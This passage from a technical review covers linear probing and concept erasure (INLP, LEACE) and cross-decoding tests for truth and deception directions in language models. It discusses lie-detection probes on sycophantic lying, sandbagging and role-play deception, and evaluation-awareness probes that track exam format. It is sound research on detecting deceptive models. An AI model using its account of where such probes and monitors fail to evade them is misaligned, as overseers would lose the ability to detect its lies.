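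The directions found in later rounds of INLP can also be nearly arbitrary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection removing the difference between the class means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. After the first eight rounds, random projections had much the same effect as further rounds.

### Erasing a concept with LEACE

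*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same mean activation. Its method, least-squares concept erasure, makes these means equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average.

1. Subtract the overall mean and whiten the activations, using their own covariance.
2. Project each whitened activation onto the directions that covary with the labels. With two classes there is only one.
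3. Undo the whitening, and subtract the result from the original activation.

For two classes, the steps reduce to a short formula. Let *m* be the overall mean and $w = \Sigma_h^{-1}\Delta\mu$, which is parallel to the Fisher probe:

$$r(h) = h - \frac{w\cdot(h-m)}{w\cdot\Delta\mu}\,\Delta\mu$$

LEACE subtracts along the mean difference, Δμ, by an amount that the probe determines. In the earlier example, the class means were (3, 1) and (1, 1), so Δμ = (2, 0) and the overall mean is (2, 1). The probe was (4, −2). LEACE subtracts half of Δμ from the average true activation, (3, 1), and adds half to the average false one, (1, 1), so both become (2, 1). It also subtracts (1, 0) from a statement at (4, 3), which moves to (3, 3). Removing all of that statement's deviation along Δμ would have moved it to (2, 3). LEACE leaves the first coordinate at 3 because part of its high value is associated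 with the high second coordinate, which is unrelated to truth.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) points out that many transformations equalise the class means. LEACE is the one that changes the representations least on average. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE's guarantee covers only the sample used to fit the eraser, and that a nonlinear classifier may still recover the concept.

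### Domain-general and domain-specific truth directions

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues used both methods to look for truth directions of different generality in Llama-3.3-70B. Their task sets (domains) included definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements, as well as several kinds of lying. Some probes trained on one domain failed on others, but a single probe trained on all the domains worked on every one. Poor transfer between two domains therefore doesn't show that they lack a common direction.

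In stratified INLP, Ying and colleagues first train a probe on all domains together, remove its direction from the activations and repeat, which yields a set of mutually orthogonal domain-general directions. They then remove directions that only some of the domains share, and finally run INLP on each domain separately. They took five directions from all domains together and four from each single domain. It is unclear how many directions they removed before the final stage, because the number is 14 in the main text and 21 or 22 in the appendix.

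The first domain-general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on an insider trading benchmark, and the next four also worked well across domains. The domain-specific directions were highly accurate on their own domain, but their accuracy on the others was mostly close to 0.5.

This is good evidence that linear probes can detect truth, or something that accompanies it, along both general and domain-specific directions. But it doesn't show that the model has five general truth variables, because INLP could split one common mean difference over five rounds. The domain-specific directions transfer poorly partly because the procedure had already removed whatever worked across domains. Their accuracy on their own domain is more informative, although an accidental feature of that domain could also produce it. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their statements, most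 of which a language model wrote, may contain such features.

They used LEACE to look for directions between the two extremes. They erased one of the five truth types from the activations, retrained a probe on every domain, and tested each probe on all domains. The AUROC on the erased type fell to about 0.5, as expected from the theorem. The other probes still performed almost perfectly on their own domains but transferred to only some of the others, and which ones depended on the type erased.

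The most informative transfers are those between two domains that both escaped erasure. Erasing any one type should damage all these transfers roughly equally if every domain relied on the same single truth direction, and should do almost no damage if the domains shared no directions. The damage was uneven, which suggests that different groups of domains share different directions. Ying and colleagues fitted a model that could assign dimensions to any possible group of domains, and it assigned most of them to groups of three to six. This estimate is less secure than the finding of uneven damage, because ten domains form 1,023 possible groups and the fit relies on a penalty that favours using few of them.

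### Steering with the two kinds of direction

The domain-general direction detected falsehoods well, but steering with it did not make the model more truthful. Ying and colleagues tested steering at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then measured how much steering changed the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. The 14 domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the domain-general direction lowered it by 0.07.

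Both effects are small. A change of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by 1.05, and a change of −0.07 multiplies them by 0.93. The effects were close to zero on questions where the model gave the wrong answer a higher probability before steering. On the tenth of questions where its initial probabilities most strongly favoured the correct answer, they grew to about 0.10 and −0.11. Steering therefore mostly changed the model's confidence in answers that were already more likely. The effective domain-specific directions made the wrong answer less likely and barely changed the probability of the correct one. The domain-general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

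Ying and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the test questions and most of the domain-specific training sets concern factual knowledge, while the general direction also includes variation from sycophantic lying. The direction for sycophantic lying did even more harm than the general one, which supports this explanation. The second is that the general direction may be a sum of domain-specific directions, and only those individual directions affect the output. Steering on questions that tend to elicit flattery would help distinguish the two, since the sycophancy direction should do better there under the first explanation. Effects this small also need to be compared with those of random directions of the same length.

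### A subspace for the output language

The directions above came from repeated probing. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, estimated a whole subspace at once and tested it by replacing parts of the activations. They studied in-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. In one experiment, they gave Llama-3-8B English words paired with their French or Spanish translations, followed by a new word to translate. No label named the output language, so the model had to infer it from the examples.

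To find the subspace, Tang and colleagues computed the covariance between the activations at layer 30 and a matrix representing the target outputs. They then kept the fewest directions that captured 98% of that covariance, which was 92 out of 4,096.

They next gave the model Spanish examples and replaced parts of its activation at the last token with the corresponding parts from a run with French examples. The model almost never produced the French word when given Spanish examples alone, but did so 73.0% of the time when given French examples.

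| Part replaced | French word produced | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Entire activation | 52.6% | 72.0% |
| 92-dimensional subspace | 29.6% | 40.5% |
| Remaining 4,004 dimensions | 0.7% | 1.0% |

In a second test, Tang and colleagues counted how often a replacement switched the output to the other language. Replacing the subspace switched French to Spanish 66.7% of the time and Spanish to French 65.3% of the time, compared with 72.0% for replacing the entire activation and 0% for replacing the remaining dimensions. These success rates are much higher than in the first test, for reasons that are unclear. The subspace alone can't explain the difference, because replacing the entire activation also worked better than in the first test.

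The small subspace has far more influence than the other 4,004 dimensions, but it probably contains more than the choice of language. If the target matrix had recorded only French versus Spanish, its covariance with the activations would have had one dimension, not 92. The matrix must have had at least 92 columns, so it presumably also distinguished individual answers. Layer 30 is also close to the end of this 32-layer model, where the activation may already represent the French word. Replacing the subspace could then insert the word "eau" as well as the rule "answer in French". Transferring the subspace from a prompt about a different English word would distinguish these possibilities. If the subspace represents the rule, the model should still translate the word in the receiving prompt into French.

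### A shared subspace with unaligned directions

Even when two subspaces coincide and the model uses both, directions within them can represent different things. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) showed this with small one-layer transformers that learned arithmetic in two artificial languages. The languages shared no tokens, but each transformer processed both with the same internal layers. The task was addition that wraps around at 113, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12.

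For each of the two languages, Riemenschneider and Frank computed one vector for each of the 113 possible answers by averaging the final activations over all problems with that answer and subtracting the language's overall mean. Across 20 trained models, the vectors for the same answer in the two languages had an average cosine of only 0.015. They then compared the two languages' subspaces, each spanned by the eight directions along which that language's vectors varied most. The mean cosine of the principal angles was 0.944, compared with 0.211 for random subspaces.

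Their measure averages the cosines, not the squared cosines, so its chance level is higher than *k*/*d* (here 8/128 = 0.0625). A mean cosine of 0.944 implies a mean squared cosine between 0.89 and 0.94, so both measures show almost complete overlap.

An ablation showed that the models used this common subspace. Removing the variation along one language's eight directions while the model solved problems in the other language reduced accuracy by 98.9 percentage points. Removing eight random directions, or the answer directions that a separately trained model uses for the same task, reduced it by 0.1 points. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on the particular directions that the two languages use within one model.

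The vectors for matching answers could differ because addition doesn't determine which number each token represents. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant, again wrapping around at 113, keeps every sum correct. Each language can therefore arrange its numbers differently within the same subspace. When Riemenschneider and Frank also trained models to find the larger of two numbers, which depends on numerical order, the cosine between matching answers rose to 0.843. The mean cosine of the principal angles barely changed, at 0.924.

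The difference also affected transfer. A linear classifier trained in one language to detect an answer of zero had an accuracy in the other language of 50.2% for the addition-only models, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 75.9% for the models that also learned to find the larger number. Similarly, even if truth subspaces from cities and arithmetic overlap heavily, a direction that separates true from false in one domain may not do so in the other.

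The mean cosine also depended on the number of dimensions. For the addition-only models, it was 0.577 with two dimensions, 0.833 with four and 0.944 with eight. These models represent numbers as positions on several circles, each of which needs two dimensions. The value with two dimensions is probably low because the circle with the most variance isn't always the same in both languages. The mean cosine stayed near 0.93 with 16 and 32 dimensions, so the high overlap doesn't depend on choosing exactly eight.

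### Can extra dimensions explain the result?

One might object that with enough dimensions any two subspaces overlap, and a probe can read a concept from almost any subspace. Both points are correct, so a high overlap or high accuracy needs a comparison with other subspaces of the same size. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, recommend four measurements:

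- Retention is how accurately a probe reads the concept from the subspace.
- Leakage is how accurately a probe reads it from everything outside the subspace.
- Purity is how poorly a probe reads a second concept from the subspace.
- Interference is how poorly a probe reads that second concept after one removes the subspace.

Naowarat and colleagues' experiments with HuBERT, a speech model, show why retention alone is not enough. Even a random subspace with one dimension for each of the 39 speech sounds retained a good deal of information about those sounds. A larger subspace can also retain more by taking in other concepts. When they enlarged a subspace for speaker identity from 40 dimensions to as many as 700, it represented unfamiliar speakers better, but probes could also decode more information about speech sounds from it.

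The objection is weak against the output-language result, because the 4,004 remaining dimensions had almost no effect even though there were far more of them. Tang and colleagues didn't report random subspaces of equal size for that task, but they did for a related one, in which the prompt's examples showed a factual relation such as country and capital. Inserting the learned subspace from a run with a different relation made the answer fit that relation 58.8% of the time. The rate was 2.3% with a random subspace of the same size, 3.3% with a subspace from an unrelated task, and 2.5% with no intervention. The random subspace controls for the number of dimensions, and the unrelated-task subspace controls for the possibility that any directions the model uses for a task would have the same effect.

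Subspaces also need testing on data not used to estimate them. Naowarat and colleagues found that LEACE left no linearly readable speaker information when they estimated the eraser and trained the probes on the same recordings, but substantial information remained for new speakers. Similarly, if a probe still detects truth after a truth direction is erased, the cause may be incomplete erasure or a second representation.

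Like a low cosine, a low overlap doesn't show that two subspaces encode different concepts, because a model can represent the same concept redundantly. Naowarat and colleagues used logistic regression and LEACE to estimate gender subspaces in the language model BERT's activations on short biographies. A probe could read gender from either subspace as accurately as from the full activations. Removing the logistic-regression subspace left gender easy to read from the remaining dimensions, but removing the LEACE subspace left almost no gender information. Two groups could therefore find subspaces that barely overlap but encode the same concept. Measuring leakage, or how well the concept can still be read after each subspace is removed, would show whether this is possible in their data.

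## Running a cross-decoding test on new task sets

Cross-decoding applies a probe trained on one task set, unchanged, to the examples in another. This measures how well the probe's direction works on new data, whereas a cosine or an overlap only describes how two directions relate. If a truth probe trained on statements about cities also separates true from false arithmetic, at least some of what it detects is common to both.

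### Cross-classification in brain imaging

The method comes from brain imaging. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) proposed the name and reviewed the experiments that had used the method. Suppose people in a scanner either look at or touch an apple or a banana. Researchers train a classifier to identify which fruit a person is looking at from the pattern of activity across a brain region's voxels (the small volumes of tissue that the scanner measures). They then apply the classifier to activity recorded during touch. If it still identifies the fruit, the region probably represents the fruits in a similar way for both senses.

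Classifiers can work well within each of two conditions and still fail to transfer between them. In one experiment that Kaplan and colleagues review, people either performed or watched the moves of rock-paper-scissors. Activity in one part of the parietal cortex identified the move in both conditions, but a classifier trained on one condition failed on the other. The region might contain separate but intermingled groups of neurons for performing and watching. Two years later, however, another team found transfer between performed and observed actions in the same region, and Kaplan and colleagues suggest that a better way of selecting voxels may explain the difference. A failed transfer can therefore result from how the data were analyzed as well as from how the brain represents the actions.

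Cichy and Teng (2017), in *Resolving the neural dynamics of visual and auditory scene processing*, give the usual interpretation of successful cross-decoding, that the representation tolerates whatever differs between the training and test conditions. Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023), in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, argue that this interpretation is too strong, because above-chance transfer rules out only a representation that changes completely with the context. They demonstrated the problem in the primary visual cortex, where the code for a stimulus's position depends on its orientation. A classifier trained to distinguish two positions at one orientation worked at every other orientation in all five participants, with no detectable loss of accuracy. But when Soto and Narasiwodeyar compared the full distributions of the classifier's scores, they found differences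 between orientations in 17 of 20 analyses.

Part of this problem is specific to brain scanners. A voxel pools many neurons, so different groups of neurons can produce the same reading, whereas researchers can record every coordinate of a language model's activations. Even with complete recordings, a probe's AUROC of 0.8 on a new task set shows only that something the probe detects carries over, not that the model represents the concept identically in the original and new sets.

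### The procedure

1. Fix the layer, token position, pooling, estimator and regularisation in advance, or choose them on task sets that won't appear in the results.
2. Train a probe on task set A, and keep both its weights and its threshold.
3. Test it unchanged on task set B. Then train on B and test on A.
4. Train a probe on part of B and test it on the rest of B. This gives the ceiling for transfer to B. Do the same for A.
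5. Train one probe on both sets together and test it on held-out examples from each.
6. Put the results in a matrix with a row for each training set and a column for each test set.
7. Report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, and separately the accuracy at the threshold from the training set.
8. Give intervals that reflect the choice of task sets as well as the choice of items.

The size of the training set also needs to be chosen in advance. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tested lie-detection probes on kinds of lie absent from their training data. More training data raised the AUROC on familiar lies but lowered it on new ones by 0.015 to 0.028 on average, and the decline began after about 560 examples. A larger set may let the probe fit details specific to one kind of lie. Choosing the training set size that works best within a task set can therefore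 slightly reduce transfer to other task sets.

Kaplan and colleagues recommend reporting both directions of transfer, since otherwise a group could publish only the better one. They call accuracy within a condition a "soft ceiling" for transfer, soft because a probe trained on a large, clean set can sometimes beat one trained on a few noisy examples of the target. *Abstract perceptual choice signals during action-linked decisions in the human brain* uses the strength of the signal in both contexts to estimate how much cross-decoding to expect. If the observed value is lower than this estimate, the two representations don't fully overlap.

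A confidence interval that reflects only the sampling of items can be far too narrow. With 600 true and 600 false statements, an AUROC of 0.92 has a margin of error of about 0.016. But the claim that truth probes transfer is about task sets in general, and a study may test only a few. Suppose a probe has AUROCs of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.55 on five new sets. The mean is 0.78, and a 95% interval that treats the five as a sample of possible task sets runs from about 0.55 to the maximum of 1. Ten task sets give 90 transfers, but these are not independent, because each set appears in 18 of them. One way to account for this is to resample whole task sets, keeping each set's row and column of the transfer matrix together. When items are resampled, each statement should stay with its negation.

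### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose activations have two coordinates, which are normally distributed and don't covary within a class.

| Task set | Average false statement | Average true statement | Standard deviations within a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | (0, 3) | (4, 3) | 1 and 4 |
| Arithmetic | (3, 0) | (5, 6) | 1 and 1 |

The Fisher probe trained on cities points along (1, 0), and the one trained on arithmetic points along (1, 3). A third Fisher probe, trained on the same number of statements from each set, points along (1, 0.26). Each probe's threshold is halfway between the average scores of its two training classes.

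| Trained on | AUROC, cities | AUROC, arithmetic | Accuracy, cities | Accuracy, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.998 | 0.92 | 98% | 58% |
| Arithmetic | 0.59 | 1.00 | 57% | 99.9% |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 87% | 89% |

Transfer is asymmetric. The cities probe works on arithmetic because true statements have higher values on the first coordinate in both sets. The arithmetic probe relies mostly on the second coordinate, which best separates true from false arithmetic statements. For cities, that coordinate varies widely and is unrelated to truth, so its variation outweighs the useful signal from the first.

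The cities probe ranks arithmetic statements well but classifies them badly. Its threshold is 2, but false arithmetic statements average 3 on the first coordinate, so it labels 84% of the false ones true. Moving the threshold to 4 would raise its accuracy on arithmetic from 58% to 84% without changing the direction. The 58% is therefore not evidence against a common direction, though it matters to anyone who wants to use the probe on unlabeled text. By contrast, no threshold would raise the arithmetic probe's accuracy on cities above 57%.

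Plotting the scores of each class in both task sets shows this shift, which the AUROC alone would not have shown. Comparing score distributions similarly revealed differences in the visual cortex.

### What the different patterns mean

A real cross-decoding matrix can contain most of the possible patterns. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes to distinguish honest from deceptive responses in Google's Gemma 3 models, using three task sets of 2,000 examples each. In the first, system prompts told the model to answer factual questions honestly or falsely. The second used role-play that called for deception, and the third used answers that contradicted the model's own estimated belief. The AUROCs for the 4-billion-parameter version were as follows:

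| Trained on | Instructed lies | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 0.998 | 0.512 | 0.215 |
| Role-play | 0.874 | 0.982 | 0.854 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.327 | 0.488 | 1.00 |

None of the three pairs transfers in both directions. If one had, that would have been good evidence that its two probes rely on something common to both sets, because neither probe was trained on labels from the other set. What the sets have in common might not be the concept, though. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for all six transfers between lies about geography, science and history, but notes that the probe may have learned the template that all the lies shared.

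Transfer from role-play to instructed lies works (0.874), while the reverse is at chance (0.512). Transfer sometimes looks one-way only because one test set is noisier than the other. Suppose two sets have the same truth direction, but the classes are 4 standard deviations apart in one and only 1 apart in the other. Both probes then have an AUROC of 0.998 on the clean set and 0.76 on the noisy one, so transfer looks asymmetric even though the directions are identical. Comparing each value with the ceiling for its column shows whether noise is the cause. In Kumar's matrix both ceilings are above 0.98, so noise in the test sets can't explain the asymmetry. A more likely explanation is that, as in the earlier invented example, the role-play probe may rely on a signal that is present in both sets, while the probe for instructed lies relies on a stronger signal that is specific to its own set.

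One-way transfer is more informative if a theory predicted it, because many accounts can fit an asymmetry after the fact. *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts* tested a theory that the brain processes a consciously seen stimulus in all the ways it processes an unseen one, plus further stages. If so, a decoder trained on unseen stimuli should work on seen ones, but a decoder trained on seen stimuli may depend on activity that is missing when the stimulus is unseen. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether to train or test on the cleaner condition, and van den Hurk (2019) used simulations to study the asymmetry in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*.

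An AUROC near 0.5 shows that the probe's direction doesn't separate the classes in the new set, though another direction might. With 200 examples in each class, a useless probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.029, so anything from 0.44 to 0.56 is consistent with chance.

An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank the labels in reverse. The probe for instructed lies has an AUROC of 0.215 on contradicted beliefs, so flipping the direction's sign would give 0.785. The first thing to check is whether both task sets code their labels the same way. If they do, the probe probably relies on a feature that accompanies deception in one set and honesty in the other, perhaps response length. Averaging a very low AUROC with a high one would hide both results, since 0.2 and 0.8 average to 0.5, which is chance level.

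Kumar's matrix also shows why failed transfer doesn't prove that two sets lack a common direction. The probes for instructed lies and contradicted beliefs each tend to rank the other set's examples backwards, with scores of 0.215 and 0.327. Yet the role-play probe detects deception in both sets, scoring 0.874 and 0.854, so they do share a usable direction that training on either one didn't produce. Training favors whatever best separates the classes in the training set, and may give little weight to a weaker signal that would have transferred.

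This pattern did not hold in the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, where the role-play probe's AUROC was 0.774 on instructed lies but 0.222 on contradicted beliefs. Kumar took each probe from the layer that worked best on its own training set, but in the two largest models also repeated the transfers at the layer that worked best for the target set. This lowered the average AUROC by 0.048 and 0.028, so mismatched layers don't explain the failures in those two models. Kumar did not run this check on the smaller models.

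### Truth probes on ten task sets

The main transfer study for truthfulness is *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, in which Ying and colleagues used ten task sets to train and test probes in Llama-3.3-70B. They chose the sets to cover several things that people might mean by honesty:

- Five sets cover types of truth. The definitional, empirical, logical and fictional sets contain about 1,200 statements each, half of them true, on matters such as the number of sides of a triangle or who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*. The ethical set contains 4,000 short descriptions of actions, each with a verdict on whether the action is wrong.
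- The sycophantic lying set uses multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. The model first answers without any context. It then answers again after a user with impressive credentials has stated a preferred answer. In the lying cases, the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. In the honest cases, the user happens to prefer the answer that the model had already given. The model agrees with the user in both, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.
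- The expectation-inverted set contains true and false statements after a prompt that tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user now expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues count the true ones as lies.
- Three sets come from earlier honesty benchmarks, in which the model's own responses involve insider trading, deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) or lying in a role.

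The probes were the same weakly regularised logistic regressions that Ying and colleagues compared by Mahalanobis cosine. They were trained on activations averaged over the response's tokens.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one set | Held-out examples from the same set | Above 0.95 |
| One of the five truth types | The other truth types | High throughout |
| One of the five truth types | The three honesty benchmarks | High for some, low for others |
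| The five truth types | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying | About 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | About 0.28 |
| All ten sets together | Held-out examples from each set | About as high as the best single-set probe |

The transfer scores among the five truth types are probably slightly inflated, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer, probe type, pooling and regularisation to maximise average transfer among these same sets. They did not use the two difficult sets in this tuning. But tuning is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between near-perfect transfer and 0.55.

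Format could also explain the gap. In four of the truth sets, the model states a fact on request, while in the sycophancy set it picks a lettered answer. The ethical set has its own format too, in which the model replies that an action is or isn't wrong, but probes still transferred well to and from it. So a change of format isn't enough by itself to stop these probes from transferring, though some particular change might be.

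The AUROC of 0.28 is partly due to the labels in the expectation-inverted set, where the honest examples are the false statements. A probe that learned literal truth from this set would learn it with the sign reversed, so it would score false statements above true ones on ordinary statements. With its sign flipped, the probe has an AUROC of about 0.72 on the five truth types. It therefore partly tracks literal truth, and describing the result as a failure to generalise would overlook that.

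Transfer in the other direction is harder to explain. The ordinary truth probes would have an AUROC close to 0 on the expectation-inverted set if they tracked literal truth whatever the prompt, and close to 1 if they tracked honesty as that set defines it. The observed 0.55 is close to neither, which suggests that the instruction to pretend changes how true and false statements differ along these directions. Earlier work that Ying and colleagues cite also suggests this, since it found that probe outputs track the answer a model has been told to give when the instructions call for deception.

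### Transfer before and after post-training

Ying and colleagues also compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with the chat models that post-training turns them into. Probes trained on four of the truth types, excluding the ethical one, had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.62 and 0.59 respectively. A third, smaller Llama model showed a similar drop.

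Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from that of other falsehoods, and suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The evidence for the shift is reasonable, though less robust outside the Llama family. In two pairs of Qwen models, the alignment between sycophancy and the other truth types fell only when the probes used much stronger regularisation. A transfer test can't show that the shift makes chat models more sycophantic, because post-training changes many other things at the same time.

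In the base models, 0.74 is far below the 0.95 or more that probes achieved within a set, so a detector trained on factual statements would have missed much of the sycophantic lying even before post-training.

### What a jointly trained probe shows

The success of the probe trained on all ten sets shows that one direction can separate the classes in each. But a joint probe can also succeed when the sets have nothing in common, so this result doesn't establish that the model has a single concept of truth that the single-set probes failed to isolate.

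Suppose there are *k* task sets with completely unrelated truth directions. In each set, the class means differ by *D* along an axis of its own, and every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A probe from one set then has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on any other. A joint probe trained on equal amounts of all the sets points along the sum of the axes. Scaled to length 1, it has a weight of 1/√*k* on each axis, so it separates the classes in every set by *D*/√*k*:

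$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{joint}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt{2k}}\right)$$

With *D* = 4.4, each set's own probe has an AUROC of 0.999.

| Number of unrelated sets | Transfer between sets | Joint probe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.986 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

A joint probe loses very little performance when it combines two or three unrelated directions. It loses more when it combines ten, unless the classes are even further apart. At *D* = 10, it would still reach 0.987 on ten sets.

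Ying and colleagues' ten sets are clearly not all unrelated, since the five truth types transfer to one another. It is still unclear whether the two difficult sets, sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, share a direction with the truth types. If factual truth had one shared direction and each of these kinds of lying had its own, the three directions would behave roughly like three unrelated sets in the table, and a joint probe would do almost as well as the individual ones. The joint probe did do almost as well, but that result is compatible with either a single concept or three separate ones added together.

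Ying and colleagues tested the joint probe on held-out examples, but these came from the same ten task sets as its training data. A stricter test is to train the probe on all but one set and test it on the remaining one. If the sets were unrelated, the AUROC would be 0.5 however many sets the probe was trained on.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) ran this kind of test on a related concept, whether an answer is correct. Probes could detect correctness on the dataset they were trained on, but they transferred poorly to others. Training on three datasets and testing on a fourth improved transfer in all five instruction-tuned models. In Qwen2-7B, the gains over training on a single dataset were 31 percentage points for science questions and 28 for commonsense questions. In Mistral-7B, they were 42 and 33 points. Training on several datasets presumably made the probe rely less on signals specific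 to one dataset and more on signals they shared.

The same training added only 0.3 to 5.2 points in GPT-2 models. These are base models, but they are also older and less capable, so the comparison doesn't show that instruction tuning creates the shared direction. Where transfer did improve, this is stronger evidence of a common signal than joint success on familiar sets. But the signal may not be correctness, because the left-out set could share a confound with the others.

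Ying and colleagues recommend training lie detectors on data that are as diverse as possible, but warn that the detectors may still miss new kinds of deception. Their test of a joint probe doesn't measure how often this would happen, because they trained the probe on examples of every kind of lie in the test.

### Two languages with known shared variables

With natural text, nobody knows which variables two task sets share, so nobody can check whether a transfer test gave the right answer. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating two artificial languages. Each sentence grows as a tree. A symbol at the top expands into lower symbols according to fixed rules, these expand in turn, and the lowest level consists of the words. The two languages share symbols and rules at the upper levels but not at the lower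 levels. A sentence and its translation therefore have the same upper-level symbols, which serve as their shared meaning, but no words in common.

Doshi and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next word in both languages. They first compared the geometry of the activations by checking whether sentences that are neighbours in one language have translations that are neighbours in the other. They often did in the middle layers. The similarity appeared even between two models each trained on only one of the languages, so it doesn't require the languages to use the same directions.

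They then trained linear probes to read one of the shared upper-level symbols from sentences in the first language, and tested the probes unchanged on the second. When the model's training data included mixed sentences, made by replacing parts of a sentence with their equivalents in the other language, the probes transferred once the model had trained on enough sentences. Without mixed sentences, the probes did not transfer well, and more training data didn't help.

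The number of sentences needed was inversely proportional to the mixing rate. Doshi and colleagues explain this by how many chances the model gets to connect the two languages. If it trains on *P* sentences and a fraction ε of the replaceable parts come from the other language, the number of chances is proportional to ε*P*. A mixing rate of 1% therefore requires ten times as many sentences as a rate of 10% to give the same number of chances. Without mixing, training does not reward the model for putting the same symbol along the same direction in both languages.

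The same variable underlies both languages in this experiment, and the model represents it in both, but a readout learned in one language doesn't work in the other. The failed transfer is evidence that the model uses different coordinates for each language, but it would be misleading as evidence that the data has different underlying variables. Riemenschneider and Frank's modular-arithmetic models behaved similarly, using the same subspace for two languages but arranging the answers differently within it.

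When a probe fails to transfer between two task sets, training a joint probe on both would not show whether they share an underlying variable. For their theoretical calculations, Doshi and colleagues describe an idealised network that stores two languages in separate blocks of coordinates. A probe trained on the first language has weights only in the first block, so it gives every sentence of the second language the same score. A joint probe can have suitable weights in both blocks and decode the shared symbol in either language. Transfer fails and the joint probe succeeds here because the network stores one variable in two places, but the earlier calculation with unrelated axes produced the same pattern from unrelated concepts.

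Neither the transfer matrix nor leaving out a task set can distinguish one concept stored in two places from two unrelated concepts, because a probe trained only on the first artificial language fails on the second in both cases. Doshi and colleagues can still tell these apart by checking whether a sentence and its translation have corresponding neighbours, which unrelated concepts would not produce. Two sets of truth statements usually have no such item-by-item correspondence, and a true/false label gives only two groups to compare. Researchers who suspect that a model stores one concept in two places therefore need task sets with matched items, such as the same claims in two languages or two framings.

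## Ruling out shared wording and other confounds

A truth probe trained on statements about cities can transfer to arithmetic without detecting truth. For example, if false statements tend to be longer in both sets, the probe could be responding to length. Wording, format, source and what the user seems to expect can act as cues in the same way. Successful cross-decoding rules out a cue only if its relationship to the labels differs between the two sets.

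### Exam format in place of evaluation

Research on evaluation awareness often has this problem, because the evaluation prompts come from benchmarks and look like exam questions, while the ordinary prompts come from real chats. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated context from format by building prompts with all four combinations of the two. Devbunova trained a standard probe only on benchmark questions and unaltered user requests, and a second probe on all four groups. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B.

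| Prompts | Context and format | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation, exam format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening turns from a dialogue benchmark | Evaluation, free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Deployment, free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as exam questions | Deployment, exam format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe detects exam format. Length can't explain its errors, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training groups. Formality can't explain them either, because the probe almost never classified user requests as evaluation when they were rewritten in an academic tone without the exam layout. Some rewritten questions accidentally included the answer, which partly hid the effect. The probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation until Devbunova removed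 those answers.

The second probe may have learned another cue. The requests in both deployment groups came from the same collection of chats, so a prompt's source still predicts its label. The test prompts also came from the same four groups as the training prompts. When given 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, the probe classified none as evaluation, although benchmark prompts are tests. It may detect differences in content between the sources, or harmful requests may resemble user requests more than they resemble exam questions.

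Models' own judgements can depend on format too. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked open models whether a text came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 0.676 on chat transcripts but 0.508 on Devbunova's prompts, because it labelled nearly everything in exam format as evaluation. In another of their tests, which used rewritten prompts, the models' own answers fell below chance, but linear probes had an AUROC above 0.98. The activations therefore still distinguished the classes, but such a test rules out only the cues that the rewriting changed.

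### The same templates around new questions

In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for six internal variables, including whether somebody is evaluating the model, how capable it is and how much effort a task needs. For each variable, they placed one of two opposite framings before the same question. For evaluation awareness, they described the question either as one whose answer would be scored for correctness or as a casual one from a friend. They made 200 pairs per variable and trained logistic probes at the last token of the prompt.

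Li and colleagues trained the probes for four variables on mathematics problems and the probes for the other two on multiple-choice knowledge questions. They then tested the probes, unchanged, on short factual questions about subjects such as history and sport. They report a mean accuracy of 0.81 for the Qwen family and 0.54 for Llama-4-Scout, where guessing gives 0.50. The 0.81 matches the average of the three smaller Qwen models, while the average of all four is 0.79.

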